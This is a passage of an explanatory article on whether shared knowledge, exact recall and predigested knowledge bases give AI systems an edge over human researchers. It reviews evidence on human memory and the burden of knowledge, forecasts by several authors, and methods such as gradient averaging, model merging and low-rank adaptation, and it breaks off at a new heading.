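# Knowledge sharing, eidetic memory and predigested knowledge bases as advantages of AI over human researchers

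## What limits a human researcher's knowledge and memory, and how does a language model differ?

Knowledge sharing, eidetic memory and predigested knowledge bases are three advantages that AI systems may have over human researchers. A scientist takes in information slowly, can think about only a few items at once, forgets much of what they read, and can pass on what they know only by talking, writing or demonstrating. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, store and transfer information differently. Some forecasters and AI researchers expect this difference to raise research productivity, the number of new results per unit of research effort.

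An AI system's advantage in knowledge or memory helps research only if the system has that advantage, can use it, and is working on research held back by a lack of knowledge or memory. For example, perfect memory does little to help a laboratory that is waiting six weeks for cell cultures to grow.

### Working memory and the speed of speech

Working memory is what a person can hold and manipulate in mind at one time, such as the carried digit in a sum or the start of a long sentence still being read. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised the evidence and estimated that people can hold roughly seven items. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan used many kinds of data to argue for a smaller limit of three to five chunks.

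Most people cannot repeat twelve unrelated digits after hearing them once. Existing knowledge can help by binding several items into one group, called a chunk. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, where someone who recognises an emergency number and James Bond's code has four things to remember instead of twelve. The number of items people can recall also depends on the material. They can recall around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

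Silent rehearsal accounts for some of that variation. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan that stopped people from repeating words under their breath. They then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair, so people recalled twice as many words when the chunks were pairs. Expertise helps in the same way, because a chemist sees one benzene ring where a beginner sees six carbon atoms and their bonds. The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* recommends building up long-term knowledge to get more out of a fixed capacity. That takes years of training, so how much a person can hold in working memory depends on how long they have trained.

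The speed of speech is a second limit. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts aloud. They measured how many syllables each person spoke per second and used separate written collections to estimate how many bits of information a syllable carries in each language. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries one bit if guessing it is like choosing between two possibilities, two bits if there are four, and eight bits if there are 256. Languages with more information per syllable were spoken more slowly, and multiplying the two measures gave an average of about 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

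At that rate, an hour's lecture carries about 141,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The figure measures how predictable the syllables are and is a poor measure of what the ideas are worth, since one remark to the right listener can save a year of work. People also read, draw and point, but the rate gives a sense of scale. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits (AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage). Dictating a billion bits at 39 per second would take almost 300 days without sleep. The listener would then have to remember it all, and much of what an experienced researcher has is tacit knowledge, skill and judgement that they have never put into words.

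### The burden of knowledge

People are born with almost no expertise and acquire it at a limited pace, so it can't be handed over as quickly as a machine tool. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) built a theory of innovation on this difference in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*. If discoveries add to what is known, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything itself. Newcomers can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

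Jones models this by treating the knowledge behind an application, such as aircraft or drugs, as a circle. Each innovator learns a share of the circle, called the breadth *b*, and the knowledge has a depth *D*. This education costs (*bD*)^ε, where ε sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. Turning an idea into a product requires the whole circle, so the smallest workable team is 1/*b* people, rounded up. If each innovator covers 40% of the circle, a team needs three people. As the economy advances, depth grows in proportion to productivity raised to a power δ. Innovators spend more on education as incomes rise, but if δ is greater than 1/ε, the extra spending doesn't keep up with the growing depth. Breadth then shrinks from one generation to the next, and teams grow.

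The evidence comes from about 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Average team size rose 35%, from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories. Jones measured specialisation by how often people who patented alone switched fields for their next patent, a tendency that declined by about 6% per decade. Age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade among people who first appeared in the records between the ages of 25 and 35.

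That last measure is a proxy for the length of training. In 31 of the 36 categories, the first invention came at about age 29, roughly a decade after the end of secondary school. The age window itself keeps the average near 30, so the upward trend is more informative than the level. Other studies that Jones cites also suggest that training grew longer. The time doctoral students took to finish rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, and postdoctoral posts became more common in the life sciences. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that the mean age at which people made noted innovations rose by six years over the twentieth century. Later starters did not make up the loss by being more productive after early middle age.

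Jones measured the depth of knowledge in a field by the size of the tree of earlier patents behind each new one. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors were hardly older at first invention. Drug patents listed 2.91 inventors on average and amusement device patents 1.41, yet first-time inventors in both fields were about the same age. Jones argues that people choose fields partly by what they expect to earn. People won't study an extra ten years for the same income, so fewer enter a hard field until its rewards match those of other fields, and those who do enter learn a smaller part of it.

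Jones found birth dates for only 56,281 of 224,152 inventors, by matching names and postcodes against a public website, and those inventors were not a random sample. Patents are also only one kind of research output, and teams may grow for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as the price of equipment. Jones accepts that each trend could have some other cause. Other causes explain the combination less easily, because people who study longer should end up with broader knowledge, but these inventors became more specialized.

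Jones saw two ways to escape the burden besides a run of unusually rich opportunities. A scientific revolution might simplify a field, so that students have less to learn, or people might find faster ways to transfer knowledge between generations. Jones remarked that the rate of transfer "probably faces physiological limits", but those limits do not apply to software. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing mass of required knowledge among the barriers that AI could in principle lower, by making existing knowledge easier to navigate and by letting smaller teams take on larger projects. It also records a dispute over whether research productivity is falling at all. Some economists hold that ideas are getting easier to produce, and others that the measurements are flawed.

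### More papers than anyone can read

Meanwhile, the literature has kept growing. NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), from the United States government's science statistics agency, counts 3.53 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024, 61% more than the 2.19 million in 2014. Some of the increase is worthless. The agency cites reports that paper mills, which sell authorship of fraudulent articles, double their output every year and a half.

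Researchers' reading has not kept up with the literature. Surveys led from the University of Tennessee have asked researchers about their reading since 1977, and the number of articles they reported rose for decades. Then, according to Scientific American, the figure for American scientists and social scientists fell from 27 a month in 2005 to 22 in 2012. Carol Tenopir, who led the study, thought that people had probably run out of time to read. The Tennessee group's 2018 international survey, published as *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019), found an average of 19.9 a month, or about 239 a year. Respondents spent an average of 58.7 minutes on each article, or about 234 hours a year. About a third of these readings were of articles they had read before.

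The 2018 sample was small, with 606 usable responses, most from engineers and social scientists. Reading also varied widely around the averages, and the median respondent read ten articles a month. But no plausible correction would close the gap between what one person reads and what is published. A person who reads 239 articles a year reads one of every 14,750 published. Even within the biological and biomedical sciences, which make up 12% of the total, the ratio is about one in 1,770. Reading everything from 2024 at the same reading speed would take more than 1,700 years of full-time work.

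Nobody needs to read everything, and part of a researcher's skill is knowing what to skip. The problem is the relevant results a researcher never finds, and a count of papers doesn't measure how many there are. Habits have also changed since 2018. In Elsevier's survey of more than 3,000 researchers, *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 61% used AI tools to find and summarise the latest research.

### How a language model works

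A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Each token has a number in a fixed list, and the model first replaces each token with a long row of numbers for use in later calculations.

The calculation uses the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are set by training. The developer's computers run the model on a passage, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and calculate what small change to each weight would have improved the predictions. They make those changes and repeat the process over trillions of tokens. What the model retains about chemistry or French grammar is spread across many weights. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, so a fairly large model fits on an ordinary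 portable drive. The weights don't change in normal use after training, so a model that finished training in June has nothing in its weights about a paper from July.

When a user sends a question, its tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. The key works something like an index entry, and the value holds the content to pass along. The model also computes a "query" for the newest token and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then mixes the earlier tokens' values into its calculation, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. This operation, called attention, lets a word on page 1 affect how the model processes a word on page 40. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

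The text that a model can take into account in this way is its context window, which is measured in tokens. Some current models accept a million tokens. If a scientific paper runs to 6,000 words, or 8,000 tokens, a window of that size holds about 125 papers, half as many as the average respondent in the Tennessee survey read in a year. Experimenters have also measured how well models use the material in such long windows.

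Keys and values for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the computer saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. This cache needs far more memory than the text itself. For example, a model with 80 layers might save eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each made up of 128 numbers, which are typical dimensions for large open models from 2024. At two bytes per number, each token takes about a third of a megabyte, some 80,000 times the space that its letters occupy. A paper of 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 gigabytes.

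An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of machines and run many instances at once, each with its own context and cache. They all start with the same training, like thousands of researchers who took the same degree and read the same books, but they are separate from then on. If one instance discovers a fault in a software library during a long task, the others have no access to that discovery, and it is lost when the session ends unless something has saved it.

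### Weights, context and external store

A model can keep knowledge in three places. Suppose a chemist measures the melting point of a new compound and wants an AI system to use the figure. The chemist can type it into the conversation, which puts it in the context. That instance of the model can then use the exact figure immediately, but other instances can't, and it is available only while the conversation lasts.

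The chemist can also write the figure to a file or database that the system can search. This external store lasts indefinitely, any number of instances can read it, and a person can open it and correct mistakes. However, an instance can use the figure only after looking it up and copying it into its context, and it may never look if it has no reason to suspect that the figure exists.

The third possibility is further training, which puts the melting point into the weights. Every instance that runs from the new weights can then use it without a search, alongside everything else learned in training. Training is slower and costs more, though, and recall from weights is less exact than recall from context. A fact stored in the weights also can't be corrected by simply editing a line of text.

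Comparing a model's weights to human long-term memory and its context window to working memory is useful up to a point. The context window is the nearest thing a model has to working memory, but it holds raw text, while the four chunks a person can hold are digested ideas that may each stand for years of study. Bostrom similarly warns about comparing human working memory with a computer's memory chips, although he still expects digital minds to have the larger working memory.

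### Which human limit each advantage would remove

Human researchers pass on knowledge through speech, writing and apprenticeship, which limits how fast one person can teach another. Knowledge sharing, as proposed for AI, would remove that limit by sending what one instance of a model learns to all the others as changed weights, stored notes or internal numerical states. In Bostrom's version, a billion copies of a program synchronise their databases so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that the copies must store knowledge in a common format, which makes sharing easier between copies of one model than between unrelated models.

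In people, eidetic memory means exact recall of what they once took in. Writers apply the term loosely to AI, proposing that a model could keep a large amount of material in view and reproduce it accurately. A person forgets, and can hold only about four chunks of information in mind at once.

A predigested knowledge base is scientific knowledge that people or machines have already extracted from papers, reconciled, weighed and arranged. An AI system could use it to work from the state of a field without going back to the sources. This would remove both the burden of knowledge that Jones describes and a reading list too long to finish.

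## What exactly is claimed, and by whom?

The idea that software could remember more than people and share knowledge faster is older than large language models. Its early proponents wrote about digital minds in general, including kinds that may never exist. Forecasters have since applied it to AI systems that do research.

### Digital minds in general

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares people with artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are programs with abilities as broad as a person's, and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds running as software. Sotala asks what could give these digital minds more "optimization power" than humanity. Optimization power is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its allies and resources as well as its intelligence. Sotala says little about science, which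 is only one use of that ability.

Sotala expects digital minds to communicate better than people. Words are symbols that each listener connects to their own concepts, and people misunderstand one another when those connections differ. Two chemists may both call a sample pure and mean different things by it. Copies of one mind would have nearly identical concepts, so they would misunderstand one another less often. They could also transmit far more information at once than speech can, and might exchange thoughts directly.

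Skills could spread in a similar way. If a skill can be cleanly separated from the rest of a mind, the first mind to master it could package it as a module and give it to all the others. Sotala takes an extreme case from an earlier paper by Bostrom, in which a whole population relies on a few shared modules and each member learns very little for itself.

The argument for a larger working memory is more tentative. When Sotala was writing, computers were gaining power mainly from parallel processors, which speed up only work that can be divided into separate parts. Amdahl's law gives the speedup as 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of the work that can be divided and *n* is the number of processors. If 90% of a program can be divided, no number of processors can make it run more than ten times faster. The extra processors could still let a mind follow more trains of thought and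 weigh more considerations in one decision, which Sotala compares to a larger working memory. Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in people and across species, but these are weak evidence about software.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds, and AI Impacts reprints the list. People need long training and mentorship to acquire skills that digital minds could pick up by swapping data files. Bostrom also suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp complex relationships that people have to calculate slowly. He is less sure that people run short of long-term memory, because they take in information so slowly that they may never fill it. If they never do, a larger store would be of little use to a mind that still read at human speed.

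### AI systems as researchers

The boldest version of the claim covers only AI research. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that automated researchers will have read every machine learning paper, studied every experiment their laboratory has run and learned from each of their copies. They would keep millions of lines of code in context. A company would train one and copy it, which is easier than training 100 million recruits. The copies would share context and perhaps read one another's internal numerical states. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has also suggested that advanced AIs could copy themselves by the thousand, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*.

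Aschenbrenner tells of an intern at a leading AI company who kept proposing experiments, which the supervisor kept rejecting because the results were predictable. The supervisor's intuition came from years of earlier experiments, and it saved computing time. Aschenbrenner expects a system that has absorbed the whole literature and every past result to have much better intuition, which would speed up research. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that most projects would need only a third to a tenth as much computing power if researchers avoided trivial bugs, got things right the first time and ran only the most informative experiments. This estimate is informal, and avoiding bugs takes care as well as memory.

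Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the claim to technology as a whole. Evolution shaped human brains for survival, but developers could train AI systems specifically for research. Such a system could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics discovered five years ago. It could master many fields and apply insights from one to another, or concentrate on a single problem for thousands of human lifetimes. These advantages would lift the burden of knowledge that Jones describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse only imply that AI systems would share knowledge. They think a million years of study is possible because AI systems run fast and in parallel, so whatever the parallel copies learn has to end up in one system.

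In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. The company could copy its best engineers, with their tacit knowledge intact, and whole teams that work well together. A central model would absorb what the copies learned, whether through written summaries, internal states or direct changes to its weights. Patel describes the result as perfect knowledge transfer, although he is only "25% sure" that automated firms will work roughly as he describes.

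Researchers at Google DeepMind make a more careful list in Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Their table has six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- a larger working memory and greater capacity to memorise
- the ability to move from one computer to another
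- copying without loss, including of everything the system has learned since it started running
- sharing of experience at high bandwidth

Two of these entries are based partly on what present systems can do, such as take in several books in seconds, and on their having memorised large parts of the internet. Genewein and colleagues expect all six advantages to grow with computing power. They add two caveats about sharing. Copies can average their weight changes only if they are alike, and a recording of one system's experience may not be enough to teach another how to make decisions. For example, hospital records might show that patients who received a drug recovered. If the doctor chose those patients because of something the records leave out, a system that learns from them will draw the wrong conclusion about the drug.

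High bandwidth may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and abstractions because they can communicate so little at once. A machine that can send everything has less need to work out what matters. In a footnote, Patel similarly suggests that AI firms may want to keep communication in tokens because compressing information turns it into insight. Training on human text seems to give models some of the abstractions people have already formed, but Genewein and colleagues do not know whether that is enough.

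### Common formats and modifiable minds

Bostrom says direct memory transfer requires a standard format, which rules out the earliest uploads, presumably because each brain stores memories in its own way. Unrelated language models can still send one another text, as people do, but they lack the advantage of direct transfer.

In Sotala's account, better communication, transferable skills and the benefits of extra processors also depend to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Sotala allows that intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, in which case improving minds could be difficult and slow. Copying also requires enough hardware to run the copies. Sotala therefore leaves open how far digital minds could realise any of these advantages.

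Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that neural networks, which include language models, are not easy to understand or modify. They have no separate parts that an engineer could inspect, repair or reuse. Training a network on a new task also tends to destroy what it learned before. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples into the new training, but the store of old examples keeps growing, and so does the computation needed to go through it again.

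This is a problem for only some of the claims. A company can copy a model without understanding it, and the copies start with the same concepts, so Sotala's argument about misunderstandings still applies. Training can also change a model even if nobody knows what each weight does. The problem is most serious for the idea of skill modules, because a skill with no clear boundary is hard to move from one network to an unrelated one.

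### The argument in four steps

None of these authors sets out a complete argument that runs from memory or sharing to faster research. Their texts together suggest one with four steps:

1. Digital systems can store more knowledge than people, or pass it on faster.
2. Actual AI systems can use this ability in their work.
3. The matching human limit slows research down.
4. No other limit takes over as soon as AI removes that one.

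Suppose a model has memorised every paper on battery electrolytes. That speeds up battery research only if the model notices when a paper is relevant, if laboratories are making mistakes because they have missed papers, and if new electrolytes are not already waiting months for testing equipment. The table shows what each source offers for each step.

| Source | Digital systems have the ability | AI systems can use it | The human limit slows research | No other limit takes over |
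|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Argument | Open question | Nothing specific | A passing remark |
| Bostrom's list | Argument | Assumption, given a common format | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Situational Awareness | Assertion | Prediction | Argument for AI research | Argument for AI research |
| Forethought | Brief argument | Assumption | Argument about researchers' labour in general | Argument |
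| Genewein and colleagues | Argument, partly from current models | Open question for groups of copies | Brief argument | Open question |

The case that human limits slow research is weaker than it looks. Forethought maintains that the supply of skilled researchers has historically driven and limited technological progress. That may be true, but adding scientists with ordinary memories would ease that shortage without doing much to increase what each scientist knows. Genewein and colleagues address individual knowledge more directly when they observe that human culture passes through narrow channels, so people must compress what they know and others must reconstruct it. They don't measure how much this slows research. Jones's patent data are better evidence that the limits of each researcher's knowledge matter, although they don't show how much faster research would go without those limits.

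MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other limits would not cancel the gains. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few physical experiments, and overall progress depends on the average across fields, so it could be fast even if particle physics and medicine made no progress. Where experiments are necessary, AI researchers could put enormous effort into designing them, reuse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. They conclude that AI would more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. This conclusion also depends on their estimates of how fast AI research effort will grow.

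Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important bottleneck in AI research, and expects automated researchers to use it at least ten times as effectively as humans do. In Situational Awareness he also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if more research effort would speed up AI so dramatically. Bradbury's example shows that adding researchers may not help much. But academics have less computing power than the companies and also cannot see their unpublished results, so the example doesn't show whether researchers most need computing power or shared knowledge.

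Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that even purely digital researchers working at superhuman speed will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. They also list an "abstraction barrier" as a possible bottleneck. AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data. A system could then have perfect recall of the literature and still lack the concept needed to solve a problem. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether this or any other bottleneck will matter much.

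The value of an AI system's faster reading depends on whether it is meant to save researchers time or to cover more papers. Respondents in the 2018 Tennessee survey spent about 234 hours a year reading articles, or 12% of a 2,000-hour working year. If an AI system did that reading instantly and nothing else changed, a rough calculation with Amdahl's law suggests that the researchers would finish their work only about 13% faster. But Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson, who pointed out that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. By analogy, the greater benefit may come from reading the thousands of papers that nobody on the project would have opened, though its size depends on what those papers contain.

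### An individual or a community?

Nobody does research with an unaided brain, yet many of these comparisons set a digital mind against one person. A chemist who can hold four chunks of information in mind also has a notebook, a library, a search engine and colleagues, and may well use AI. Having memorised large parts of the internet gives a model a large advantage over any individual, but a smaller one over a research community, which can use the internet itself. The community may still have no one who has read both of the papers that together would solve a problem.

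Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to intelligence in general in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that modern people are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors because of accumulated tools and knowledge, though their biology is the same. They regard AI as another such tool. On this view, the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. Someone with an AI assistant can draw on everything the assistant has stored, but still has to take in its findings at reading speed.

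Genewein and colleagues use both baselines. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of a median individual, and superintelligence as one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the technology because the baseline would otherwise rise as tools improve, and the experts could in theory match a superintelligence on any task by building one first. A system could easily have a better memory than the median individual and still fall far short of the experts.

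The objection based on organisations is older. As Sotala reports it, Bach (2010) argued that companies, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would make them more powerful without bringing about a change in kind. A forum essay, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, adds that organisations can already improve their own thinking by raising money, hiring analysts, buying computers and funding AI research.

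Sotala replies that organisations have only some of the advantages of digital minds. They can do more work in parallel by adding people, but their members don't think any faster. Peer review corrects some biases, while groupthink creates others. Organisations cannot copy their members or transfer a skill directly from one member to another. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups can divert them from their goals. This reply applies only to organisations made up entirely of people, so it doesn't rule out Bach's prediction. A university that runs ten thousand copies of a model is still an organisation, and would have both sets of advantages.

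Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* supports Sotala's side. Patel argues that successful companies can't reproduce themselves because their abilities depend on particular people and a culture that is hard to pass on, whereas a company of AIs could copy both. The essay also quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains that innovate more when information flows freely among many minds. Millions of AI copies that share everything they learn would seem ideal by that standard.

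However, copies of one model may have less knowledge to share because they are so alike, even though their likeness makes sharing easier. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to diversity, which lets specialists achieve things together that a uniform group cannot. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, and giving them different instructions may not make them different enough. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel and not from specialising, and they leave open how far a group of similar models could improve on that.

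The forum essay *Limits to Learning* takes the community baseline further and attributes almost all of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to cumulative culture, the discoveries that people copy from one another and pass on. For instance, European explorers died in the Arctic because they didn't know what the Inuit knew about shelter, clothing and hunting. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries, and none of them came up with the Hindu-Arabic system. The essay argues that an AI system depends just as much on what others have found, and that new knowledge comes from slow trial and error.

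More memory would then bring diminishing returns. A reader can get most of the useful information from a hundred papers by skimming them and concentrating on the most promising. The author adds that people with hyperthymesia, who remember their own lives in extraordinary detail, have no clear advantage. But remembering one's own life is a poor test of what it would be like to remember chemistry in the same detail. Finding the right hundred papers among the millions published each year is also a much bigger task than skimming them.

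A commenter objected that some people are far better than others at copying and repurposing ideas, so individual differences matter more than the essay allows. The author replied that even John von Neumann's contributions were fairly incremental. Either way, if intelligence depends mostly on accumulated discoveries, as the essay assumes, then minds that pass them on quickly and completely should do well. The author accepts part of this, warning that large numbers of easily duplicated AI agents could develop their own culture and advance it together.

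The author also makes an exception for the board game Go. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience within days, because it could generate almost unlimited data by playing against itself. Much of mathematics resembles Go in this respect, since a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory, whereas a chemist with a new compound still has to make it and test it. The 2026 results that Genewein and colleagues list include OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time.

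## How can AI systems pass on what they have learned or are thinking?

Separate copies of a model need a way to share their discoveries. They may also need to share unfinished thoughts, as when one copy plans an experiment and another takes over halfway through. Developers can combine changes to the copies' weights, transfer internal states from one copy to another, or keep a store of notes that every copy can read.

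### Gradient averaging

Developers already use gradient averaging to train large models. Suppose 1,000 copies start with identical weights and each reads a different batch of text. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how its prediction errors would respond to a small change in each weight. The computers average the 1,000 lists, and every copy makes the same update:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₀₀₀)/1000

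Here *g*₁ is the first copy's gradient and *η* sets the size of the step. If the batches are the same size, the average is the gradient a single copy would have computed from all 1,000 batches. Each copy therefore learns from text it never processed. The copies also finish the step with identical weights, so they can repeat the process indefinitely.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts this with learning in brains and in analog computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware. The connection strengths in one such machine are useless in another, so a younger machine can only learn to mimic an older one's outputs. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

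In an interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, Hinton estimates how much more information copies of a model can share than people can. Copies with a trillion weights share about a trillion bits each time they exchange gradients, or one bit per weight, which is enough to indicate whether the weight should go up or down. A sentence carries perhaps 100 bits, so one exchange is as large as ten billion sentences. At the 39 bits per second that Coupé and colleagues measured, a person would need about 810 years to speak a trillion bits. At the rate Hinton assumes, at most ten bits per second, it would take more than 3,000 years.

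He concludes that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing knowledge. In the abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, the figure is "millions of times". He doesn't specify in either place how long an exchange takes, which affects any comparison of speeds. If it takes a minute, the copies send bits about 430 million times as fast as a speaker.

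Hinton expects sharing to matter even more for AI agents that act in the real world. A computer can process stored images as fast as its chips allow, but it can't speed up a fermentation that takes three days. Ten thousand copies, each running one fermentation, would gather 82 years of experience in those three days, and averaging would give all of it to every copy.

### How much the copies learn from each exchange

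The trillion-bit gradient that one copy of a model sends to the others is mostly redundant. The copy computes it from its current weights and the text it has just read. The other copies already have those weights, so they could compute the same gradient if they were sent the text instead.

In one training step, the copies of a large model could plausibly read four million tokens between them, or about three million words. At 150 words a minute, a person could read those words aloud in two weeks without sleep, far less than 810 years. Gradient averaging mainly saves computation, because each copy processes only its own share of the text.

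Hinton's conclusion still holds after this correction because training involves so many steps. Reading 15 trillion tokens aloud would take more than 140,000 years, and no listener would remember them. Hinton also compares one speaker with one listener, whereas a good textbook teaches a million students. But each student still has to read the book, while a copy of a model that receives an averaged gradient can learn from text that only other copies have read.

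People and models also differ in how much they learn from each bit. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimates that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds. A large language model has around a trillion connections but gets thousands of times more experience. He says that brains therefore have to extract as much as they can from each experience, while models have to pack a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections. For example, a chemist might change a whole research plan after one sentence from a colleague, but a model in training may need to see the same fact many times.

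The exchanges can also be much smaller. If the copies send two bytes for each of a trillion weights, each exchange is two terabytes. That takes 40 seconds over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second, and about four and a half hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, so companies usually train large models on chips in the same building or at a few closely linked sites. DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, lets each copy train alone for hundreds of steps before the copies combine their accumulated weight changes. In the original tests, it worked about as well as constant synchronisation. With 500 steps between exchanges, the copies send 99.8% less data. Other methods reduce the data by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. If copies can learn about as well while sending so much less, the number of bits they exchange is a poor measure of how much they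 learn.

Gradient averaging happens only during training. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, argue that continually updating the weights from an agent's experience would be too slow and require too much computation. They add that knowledge in the weights can be inflexible. For example, a model that has learned that Plato taught Aristotle may fail to say who Aristotle's teacher was. Their employer, Kioxia, makes data storage and would gain if developers kept knowledge outside the weights, but other researchers have also found this inflexibility. For now, a lesson that one deployed copy learns can reach the weights only if the developer collects a record of it and uses that record in later training.

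### Merging models that trained separately

A developer can also train copies of a model on different subjects and then combine them. The simplest way is to average their weights, which often works if the copies started from the same trained model and have not changed much since. As the copies train separately, however, their weights diverge, and averaging them can produce a bad model even when each copy is good.

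Averaging the weights of two models can lose what both have learned, because they may store the same thing in different places. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two artificial neurons. Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero, and the network adds the results. In model A, the first neuron receives *x*₁ and the second receives *x*₂. In model B, the order is reversed. Both models give 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. If a developer averages their weights, each neuron receives half of *x*₁ plus half of *x*₂, which is 0 for these inputs, so the merged model gives 0.

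A large network has billions of weights and vastly more ways to arrange the same knowledge. Two models trained from different random starting points will almost certainly arrange it differently, so developers have to match up their parts before merging them. Models of different sizes don't have the same number of weights to average. Gradient averaging avoids the problem by synchronizing copies of a model before they drift too far apart.

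Small add-on modules require less data to be transferred than a full set of weights. In low-rank adaptation, the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a correction to add to them. One grid of weights in a model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The method builds the correction for that grid by multiplying two narrow grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the original. A developer could train a module on crystallography, then send it to every copy of the same model within minutes.

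These modules are the closest existing thing to the packaged skills that Sotala imagined. But a module works only with the model it was trained for, and two modules that work well alone can interfere with each other when a developer combines them. Erden's objection that neural networks have no separable parts still applies to everything the original model knows, because the method stores only new knowledge in separate modules.

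Different models can still learn from one another's outputs, a method Hinton describes as slow. The developer has one model answer many questions and trains another to give similar answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is a small model built on Meta's Llama and trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The models need no common format except text, but the method requires a new round of training and passes on only what appears in the answers to the chosen questions.

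### Joined minds

All these methods transfer knowledge already stored in a model's weights. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) discuss a closer connection they call coalescence, in which two or more minds link up until each can consciously recall what any of them knows. Coalescence could range from an occasional exchange of information to a complete merger.

Sotala and Valpola's best argument for joining minds concerns knowledge that nobody would think to ask about. A phenomenon in economics might resemble one in physics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. An economist and a physicist could find the connection by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first need a reason to think the effort worthwhile. A joined mind could notice it directly. Sotala and Valpola also expect joined minds to duplicate less work, since each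 would know what the others were doing, and to trust one another's commitment to a shared goal.

They were writing about human brains, and the technology to connect those is far off. Between 200 and 250 million fibres join the two halves of a brain, while the implant they cite as an example of current technology had 96 electrodes. They also doubt that a biological brain can support more than one focus of attention, so two directly connected brains might end up with a single train of thought. They propose to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain. It would give several trains of thought one shared memory by combining the changes that each made to the connections between neurons, a method that closely resembles gradient averaging.

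### Passing internal states instead of text

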